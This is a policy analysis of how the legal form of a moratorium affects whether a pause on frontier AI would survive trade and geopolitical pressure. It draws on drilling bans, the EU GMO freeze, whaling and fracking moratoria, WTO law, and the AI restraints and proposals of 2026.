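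After Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House consistently used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used "artificial intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

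A near miss may have helped the New York talks. Wang Zhiyuan recounts a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the assessment and the military called off plans to board the ship. CNN published the story two days before the talks. Neither government has connected the two events, so the only evidence of a link is their timing.

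The incident channel was still only a concept in late September. Wang Zhiyuan notes that the governments had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and that China wanted the same rules to apply to both sides.

In November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails but doesn't describe them. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than a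 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) doubted that the good relations would last, given the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal. In the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that would still let companies train whatever they liked, but it would give each government some practice in checking the other's claims, and a joint pause would need much more of that checking.

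### Who could bring a trade complaint

Trade partners would have a harder time suing over an AI pause than the United States did over GMOs. The American case relied on the WTO's SPS Agreement, which covers measures to protect people, animals and plants from pests, from diseases that animals or plants carry, and from contaminants and similar hazards in food and feed. An AI model is not one of these hazards. Even if a government paused development partly because it feared that someone would use a model to design a pathogen, the danger would come from that person's actions, not from a disease in an imported product.

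Without the SPS Agreement, a complainant could not invoke the two rules that the EU broke, on undue delay and risk assessment. It would have to use more general rules, and which ones applied would depend on what the country had barred.

| What the country bars | Who might complain | Most relevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training new frontier models on its territory | Governments whose companies have laboratories there | Services |
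| Importing AI chips, or machines with new AI built in | Exporters of the hardware | Goods and technical standards |
| Selling access to new frontier models | The United States, and later perhaps China | Services and digital trade chapters |
| Exporting AI chips | Countries that want to buy them | Goods |

The WTO's main agreement on goods forbids most bans on imports and exports. Importing countries have used it to challenge export limits. In 2014, for example, the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against China's export quotas on rare earths. A ban on chip exports would therefore be open to challenge. It is less clear whether the agreement covers an AI model that a customer downloads, because governments have disagreed since the 1990s about whether software sent over the internet is a good or a service.

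A separate agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics. These rules may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, and the aims listed include safety and national security. The agreement also requires governments to complete product approvals "as expeditiously as possible", which is similar to the rule on undue delay. So a country that required approval for machines containing new AI, and then never approved any, could repeat the EU's mistake. A law that openly banned the machines would avoid that problem, but a complainant could still argue that the ban restricted trade more than necessary.

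Most customers use frontier models over the internet, so the rules on services matter more. Under the WTO's services agreement, a country has to open its market only in the sectors it has listed, but the United States and the EU both listed computer services broadly in the 1990s. The most relevant precedent is Antigua and Barbuda's 2003 complaint that American law stopped its companies from offering online betting to Americans. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a total ban on supplying a service remotely amounts to a quota of zero, which a country may not impose in a sector it has opened.

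By the same reasoning, a ban on selling new frontier models could break the rules even if it treated domestic and foreign companies alike. The country could argue in its defence that the ban was necessary to protect public order or human life. It would have a better chance of winning if the ban also covered its own companies, since the American defence in the gambling case failed partly because US law seemed to treat some domestic horse betting more leniently.

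A pause on training alone, without a ban on sales, would be harder to challenge. Foreign companies with laboratories in the country could not develop models there, but they could develop them elsewhere and still sell them in the country. The services agreement mainly covers access for foreign suppliers. It gives foreign customers no general right to a service that another country's companies have stopped developing.

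Some trade agreements have chapters on digital trade. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars discrimination against foreign digital products. It also stops governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of allowing its sale, although a regulator can demand the code for a specific investigation. A pause that applied equally to everyone would probably comply, but routinely inspecting source code to check that a foreign model was below the permitted level of capability might not.

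A government could answer even a strong complaint by invoking the WTO's security exceptions, which let it take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in a war or other emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed but would largely leave the choice of measures to the government. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs because it found no emergency. The United States has always maintained that each country judges its own security, so it would contradict itself by challenging another country's pause. When China complained in 2022 about American controls on advanced chips, the United States made the same argument, and China did not pursue the case to a ruling.

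Because the Appellate Body has no members, a country that lost before a panel could also appeal and leave the case undecided. Some governments, including the EU, China, Japan and Canada, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not. China could therefore get a binding ruling against a European pause, but the EU could leave a US case undecided by appealing.

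A country that won a trade dispute over a pause might not gain much. Permitted retaliation has to match the trade lost, and an arbitrator would have to guess the sales of models that did not exist. In the GMO case, economists could at least compare maize exports before and after the restrictions.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

A government can also threaten tariffs without going to the WTO. The closest example so far is the American campaign against the EU's digital rules, which include the AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes stricter duties on AI systems that could do more harm. The EU has not paused frontier AI, so this example shows only how a trade partner responds to milder rules.

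In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had objected in writing to a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In August, Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to restrict exports of American chips to them. In December, after the EU had fined Elon Musk's platform X, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

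The EU delayed part of the AI Act. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament accepted those dates in May 2026.

The threats may have contributed to the delay, as the Financial Times reported that the Commission had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration, but there were also good European reasons for it. The bodies that write technical standards were far behind schedule, so companies could not know in detail how to comply, and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked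 for a two-year postponement. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness had become a guide for the Commission, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

The EU did not delay the part of the Act that most resembles restraint on frontier AI. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A month earlier, a Commission spokesman had said there would be "no stop the clock" and "no pause". The rules affect American companies most, and the American mission had attacked the code that explains how to follow them. The Commission also kept fining American companies under its other digital laws.

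The EU gave way first where its own companies were complaining and its own preparations were late, rather than where American companies had the most at stake. This suggests that American threats were not the main cause. Similarly, foreign pressure over GMOs in 2004 pushed the Commission towards something it already wanted to do. The American threats may have made the delay longer or easier to agree on, but it is hard to see a large separate effect.

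The United States also did not use its strongest trade measures in the GMO dispute. A tariff on all European goods could cost far more than American exporters lost over GMOs, and a unilateral tariff does not have to match any loss. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, so such tariff threats now take longer to carry out. Other laws still allow tariffs after an investigation.

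Withholding chips could be a more effective threat. The GMO exporters wanted Europe to buy more of their product, so they could hardly punish it by refusing to sell. A European government that paused frontier training would still need American chips and cloud services to run existing models. If the United States withheld them, European users would lose services they already had, and they would put far more pressure on their government than exporters of cars or cheese would. Carrying out the threat would also be expensive for American suppliers, who would lose a large market.

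### How the two pressures would differ by country

A pause by the EU alone would mainly face trade pressure. European companies do not lead frontier AI development, so stopping them would not give anyone else the lead. But American developers would lose one of their biggest markets if the EU banned sales of their new models.

The United States, by contrast, would face more pressure from rivals than from trade partners. No trade partner could threaten it as effectively as it threatens others, and a pause on American training would give foreign governments few grounds to sue. The main pressure would be fear of China, which China could sustain just by continuing to publish better models.

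That fear is also harder to settle with a compromise. Canada and Argentina dropped their GMO complaints after the EU had approved more products and promised regular talks. Supporters of drilling in 2008 worried about paying hostile governments for oil, but a few more years of imports were not going to end American independence. An official who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory has no comparable room to bargain, and even a small chance of losing seems too great a risk to take for a pause.

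Supporters of a pause reason in the same way about losing control of AI, which they also consider permanent. The disagreement is therefore about which disaster is more likely and how much a pause would change the odds of each. A serious accident would strengthen the case for pausing, while a Chinese model clearly ahead of the American ones would strengthen the case for resuming development.

If China joined the pause, American officials would worry less about being overtaken and more about secret training. To detect it, they would need inspections or a way to track large numbers of chips, but the two governments have so far agreed only to tell each other about incidents. Countries outside the pause would lose access to better models, but none of them could put much trade pressure on the United States and China together.

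## How the legal form of a pause affects whether it survives pressure

Rising fuel prices in 2008 put the same pressure on three kinds of US offshore drilling ban, and only the statute closing most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico survived. The European freeze on GMO approvals took a different form, with no expiry date but a stated condition for ending it.

| Restriction | What it took to end it early | If nobody acted | Outcome |
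|---|---|---|---|
| US appropriations rider | Nothing, beyond waiting for the next spending law | Lapsed on 30 September | Lapsed in 2008 |
| US presidential withdrawal | One president's signature | Lasted until 2012 | Lifted in July 2008 |
| Eastern Gulf statute | A new act of Congress | Lasted until June 2022 | Ran its full term |
| EU approval freeze | The Commission using its power to approve alone | Continued indefinitely | Ended in May 2004, after the EU passed new rules |

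Bush ended the presidential withdrawal before the congressional rider lapsed, even though the withdrawal had looked safer in early 2008, when it had four years left to run and the rider had only months. He needed nobody's consent to end it, and a long term gives a pause little protection if one person can end it early.

### Form or politics in the eastern Gulf

Economic pressure alone does not explain which waters opened. Oil companies wanted the eastern Gulf more than either coast, yet it did not open first. Only one ban protected it, because neither the rider nor the withdrawal covered it by then, according to the Congressional Research Service.

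But the eastern Gulf also had unusual political protection. Florida's politicians had fought drilling there for decades, and the armed forces test weapons over the area. The statute was less than two years old and part of a bargain that gave Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama 37.5 percent of the federal revenue from certain new leases, so senators from those states had a reason not to reopen it.

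Florida's opposition can't be the whole explanation. The state's Atlantic waters, which the rider had covered, became legally available for leasing on 1 October 2008 along with the rest of the east coast. The opposition had also weakened that summer, when Florida's Republican governor, Charlie Crist, dropped his support for the federal moratorium.

The 2006 bargain is harder to dismiss, but some senators were willing to break it. Five Democrats and five Republicans proposed a compromise bill that would have opened part of the eastern Gulf more than 50 miles from shore, but the Senate never voted on it. If Congress did nothing, the ban on the coasts would end and the ban in the eastern Gulf would continue. That difference came from the legal form of the bans, and it probably mattered more in 2008 than Florida did.

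However, the legal form of a pause depends partly on politics. A coalition that can pass a fifteen-year ban is usually stronger than one that has to settle for a clause renewed each year, so the statute held up partly because its supporters were strong. Those supporters mattered again when the term was running out, and President Trump extended the closure by a decade.

### An illustrative survival calculation

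A simple model shows how much the form could matter over ten years. Suppose nine of the years are calm and one brings a shock like that of 2008. A ban that needs yearly renewal has a 2 percent chance of failing in a calm year and a 40 percent chance in the shock year. Its chance of surviving all ten is

0.98⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 50%.

Now suppose that the ban stays in force unless somebody repeals it, and that the chance of repeal is 0.5 percent in a calm year and 10 percent in the shock year. Then its chance of surviving is

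0.995⁹ × 0.90 ≈ 86%.

All four probabilities are assumptions. The next table varies them.

| Assumption | Yearly renewal | Active repeal |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 82% | 95% |
| One shock, as above | 50% | 86% |
| Two shocks | 31% | 78% |
| One milder shock (20% and 5% chance of failure) | 67% | 91% |
| One harsher shock (70% and 30%) | 25% | 67% |
| One shock that ends either kind of ban with 40% probability | 50% | 57% |

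The last row applies if politics overrides legal form in a crisis. In that case, a statute loses most of its advantage.

The rider's history gives a rough check on the 2 percent risk for an ordinary year. Congress renewed it 26 times before it lapsed. A run that long has a 59 percent chance if the risk is 2 percent each time, but only a 6 percent chance if it is 10 percent, so the risk in an ordinary year was probably well below 10 percent. The 40 percent risk for a shock is closer to a guess. Oil prices also roughly doubled in the autumn of 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Congress still renewed the rider, less than two years after the Exxon Valdez spill. One survival and one failure are consistent with 40 percent, but also with a wide range of other figures.

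The length of the pause matters as much as its form. Suppose every year has a 10 percent chance of being a shock year. Over two years, a pause that needs yearly renewal has an 89 percent chance of surviving, and one that stays in force until it is repealed has a 97 percent chance. Over thirty years, the chances fall to 17 percent and 65 percent. Legal form therefore matters less to people who want a year or two for safety work than to people who expect to need decades.

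The model also treats each year as independent of the last. But support can wear away slowly, as it seems to have done in the appropriations committees before 2008, and then a smaller shock is enough to end the pause.

### The purpose of a moratorium and its end

A moratorium can also end because it has achieved its purpose, which is how the European freeze was supposed to end. That purpose varies with people's reasons for wanting the moratorium. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve historical cases to assess proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the global climate. It distinguishes three ideal types: risk-management moratoria, bargaining moratoria and moratoria in conflicts of principle.

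A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess a danger and control it, so it should end when the safeguards are ready. The pause on recombinant DNA research, one of the twelve cases, is a good example. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on containment rules, and let most of the work resume.

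A bargaining moratorium pauses an activity while the parties negotiate, so it should end when they reach a deal or the talks clearly fail. For example, the United States and Mexico agreed in 2000 not to drill in a narrow strip along their sea border in the Gulf, where a well on one side might drain oil from the other. That moratorium ended in 2014, the year an agreement on sharing cross-border fields took effect.

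In a conflict of principle, a moratorium expresses one side's view of what is right. New evidence will not settle the dispute, so the moratorium lasts until its opponents gather enough votes or its supporters give up.

The European freeze seems to have been only partly about managing risk, which helps explain its odd ending. Its exit condition suited a risk-management moratorium, but four of the five governments that had set the condition kept voting against approvals after the EU had met it. For those four, the freeze probably had more to do with principle, or with voters at home, than their declaration implied.

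Still, the condition was useful to the Commission because anyone could check whether the EU had passed the labelling and traceability rules. A condition for ending an AI pause would be harder to check. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. No official can simply certify either, so under economic pressure opponents of a pause would declare the condition met, and supporters could deny it indefinitely.

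Unclear purposes are common too. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a climate engineering moratorium, most of which did not explain what benefit it would bring or how. The AI pause that Lifland recommends is meant both to allow more time for safety and to help secure a deal with China. These purposes could conflict if the talks failed while the models were still unsafe, but Lifland at least specifies in advance that development would then resume slowly.

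### Who can end the AI restraints of 2026

Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, is the closest thing to a pause that any leading company had announced by early December 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision.

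*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay has an exit condition, like the European freeze, but Anthropic wrote the condition, judges whether it has met it, and can drop it without anyone else's approval.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. A reader of the LessWrong post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would tempt an employee to expose it. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay, even if entirely real, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop the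 next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

A longer delay would test Anthropic more. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the company's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which might help the company defend a slowdown to shareholders. Altman said OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so he apparently expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

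The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is even easier to abandon and does not limit development. It calls for internal safety controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee at each company (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It could still be useful in a later pause, because auditors who already knew the companies could help check that training had stopped.

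Three proposals in Congress would be harder to undo if they passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

Requiring approval changes what happens if officials do nothing. If the regulator only had the power to block releases, a model would presumably go ahead unless the regulator objected, but under MONITOR it stays unreleased until the regulator agrees. A regulator that never finished its reviews could then create a de facto moratorium on new releases, much as European officials did with GMOs, though companies could still train models and use them internally.

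None of the three would be as firm as the eastern Gulf statute. That law itself closed the area and gave officials no discretion, while these would leave each decision to a department that answers to the president. A president who wanted to relieve pressure from investors could have the Commerce Department approve more models, or block fewer, without repealing anything.

Congress could also weaken the regulator with a budget rider, the kind of clause that once kept the coasts closed to drilling. A rider forbidding the Commerce Department to spend money on blocking models would let every model through. A rider forbidding spending on MONITOR's approvals might instead stop all new releases, unless the law said otherwise.

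State laws could provide a second barrier, since none of the bills would override stronger state laws. A company would then need both the federal and state restrictions to end, just as oil companies needed both the rider and the withdrawal to end. The two barriers failed in 2008 because high fuel prices undermined both within three months.

The most durable proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems.

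The treaty would have no expiry date. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend it only if all its members agreed, so neither could loosen the main terms alone. A country could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to do the following:

1. Give 12 months' notice.
2. Cooperate with inspectors who certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI.
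3. Hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable.
4. Accept that other countries may still act against it, by sabotage or military force as a last resort, if it tries to build superintelligence.

These terms go well beyond those of earlier arms treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and lets a departing country keep its factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that harsh consequences do not always work, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

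The treaty also has an easier way to change its limits. A technical body could revise definitions and methods, including the training thresholds, unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because AI changes fast, but this process would also be the obvious place for the industry to apply pressure.

| Restraint | Who can end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
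| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Pretraining waits until the company decides to start |
| White House accord | Each company, for itself | Companies follow it as far as they choose |
| MONITOR Act, if passed | Congress, while the regulator can approve individual models | New models stay unreleased |
| The other two bills, if passed | Congress, while the regulator can decline to block | New models presumably go ahead |
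| Draft treaty, if adopted | The United States and China together, or any country for itself by leaving | The halt continues |

A numerical limit can also weaken without anyone ending it. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. At that rate of progress, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after

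ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.3 years.

After five years, developers could do within the limit what had once needed 243 times as much computing power. A law that fixed the limit but did not restrict research would become less strict every year without a vote. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and its supporters would have to defend that ban as well.

### Whether a pause should be easy to end

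The features that protect a pause from pressure would also make a mistaken pause harder to end. In 1979 the US Food and Drug Administration barred group A streptococcus from certain vaccines, after an experimental vaccine in the 1960s had appeared to cause rheumatic fever. The rule had no expiry date, and the agency revoked it only in 2005, calling it obsolete and a perceived obstacle to new vaccines. The bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year, though it is unclear how much sooner a vaccine would have come without the rule.

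The benefits of AI make this worry more serious. In his November essay, Amodei recalls starting out as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for disease. If better models would speed up medical research, some people would die because a pause lasted too long.

An easily ended pause is safer only if people tend to end it when it is a mistake. If pressure ends mistaken and justified pauses equally often, a durable legal form preserves both equally. Durability is then worth having whenever the pause is more likely to be right than wrong, assuming a mistaken pause does as much harm as a justified one does good.

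Now suppose that people do notice mistakes. In the easily ended form, a justified pause survives with 50 percent probability and a mistaken one with only 20 percent. In the durable form, the figures are 86 and 80 percent. The durable form then preserves 36 percent more of the justified pauses but 60 percent more of the mistaken ones. If p is the chance that the pause is a mistake, the durable form is better when

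0.36 × (1 − p) > 0.60 × p,

which means when p is below 37.5 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show where the disagreement lies. Someone who trusts governments to tell a mistaken pause from an unpopular one should prefer a form that they can end easily.

The drilling ban is not an encouraging example. The high oil price was some reason to reconsider the ban, because it made the offshore oil more valuable, but it provided no new evidence about the risk of spills. A drop in Nvidia's shares would be even weaker evidence about whether new AI models were safe.

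Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt that is too long is easier to correct than one that is too short. Leaders could later shorten a long halt. If they ended it too soon and someone trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people used that model as well as what they trained next, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. This is a good argument for anyone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely, but a weaker one for someone like Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risk very small without a halt.

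A scheduled review partly addresses both sides' concerns. It forces governments to reconsider, but the pause continues unless they decide to end it. The draft treaty has a review conference every three years. Exemptions can also help, since they limit the harm a mistake would do and give fewer people a reason to oppose the pause. The treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

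Fewer people will also agree to a more durable pause. The 1981 rider committed Congress for only a year, which probably made it easier to pass. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages. At the end of 2026, companies could abandon the existing AI restraints on their own, and binding restraints were still proposals.

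### Moratoria that survived economic pressure

The drilling ban and the GMO freeze both ended, so they can't show how often economic pressure ends a moratorium. Studying only such cases would make moratoria look more fragile than they are. The twelve cases that Herzog and Parson collected are a better sample because some of them lasted. In one, countries stopped dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea in 1983 and agreed a decade later to ban it permanently.

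Commercial whaling, another of the twelve, is the best-known survivor. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set catch limits of zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the decision by 1990, but the limits would stay at zero unless three quarters of the voting members agreed to change them. In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies won a vote of 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. They might have gone on to end it under a simple majority rule, but the three-quarters rule kept it in place.

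The rule did not stop individual countries from whaling. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019. Neither had to give up its ships. The draft AI treaty tries to fix this weakness by taking the chips of any country that leaves. Whaling is also a fairly easy test of whether a moratorium can survive pressure, because few people still wanted to buy whale meat.

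When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, prices rose far above their usual levels, and several countries had shale gas that they did not allow companies to extract. England's moratorium on fracking, in place since 2019, was a ministerial policy, and Liz Truss's government lifted it on 22 September 2022. Germany had banned most shale fracking by statute in 2017, with a parliamentary review due in 2021 but no expiry date. The finance minister, Christian Lindner, argued for lifting the ban during the crisis, but it remained in place.

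As in 2008, the executive order was gone and the statute was intact, and it is just as hard to explain why. Germany's government included the Greens, who would probably have protected the ban whatever its legal form. In England, Truss left office within weeks, and Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium in late October, before any company had fracked a well. Restoring it, like lifting it, took only one signature, an advantage of weak legal forms that the survival calculation leaves out. If an AI pause were lifted for five weeks, however, a company might finish training a model in that time, and restoring the pause would not undo that.

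Surveys of technological restraint can have the opposite bias. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that societies hold back valuable technologies more often than people in the AI field assume. Grace's examples, which include nuclear power, human cloning, fracking and the streptococcus vaccines, show that societies do sometimes give up profitable technologies. But a list of successes can't give a success rate either, and in some cases, such as human cloning, hardly any company was losing money. The restraints on nuclear power and fracking are closer to an AI pause, because large companies wanted to go ahead and could say what the delay was costing them.
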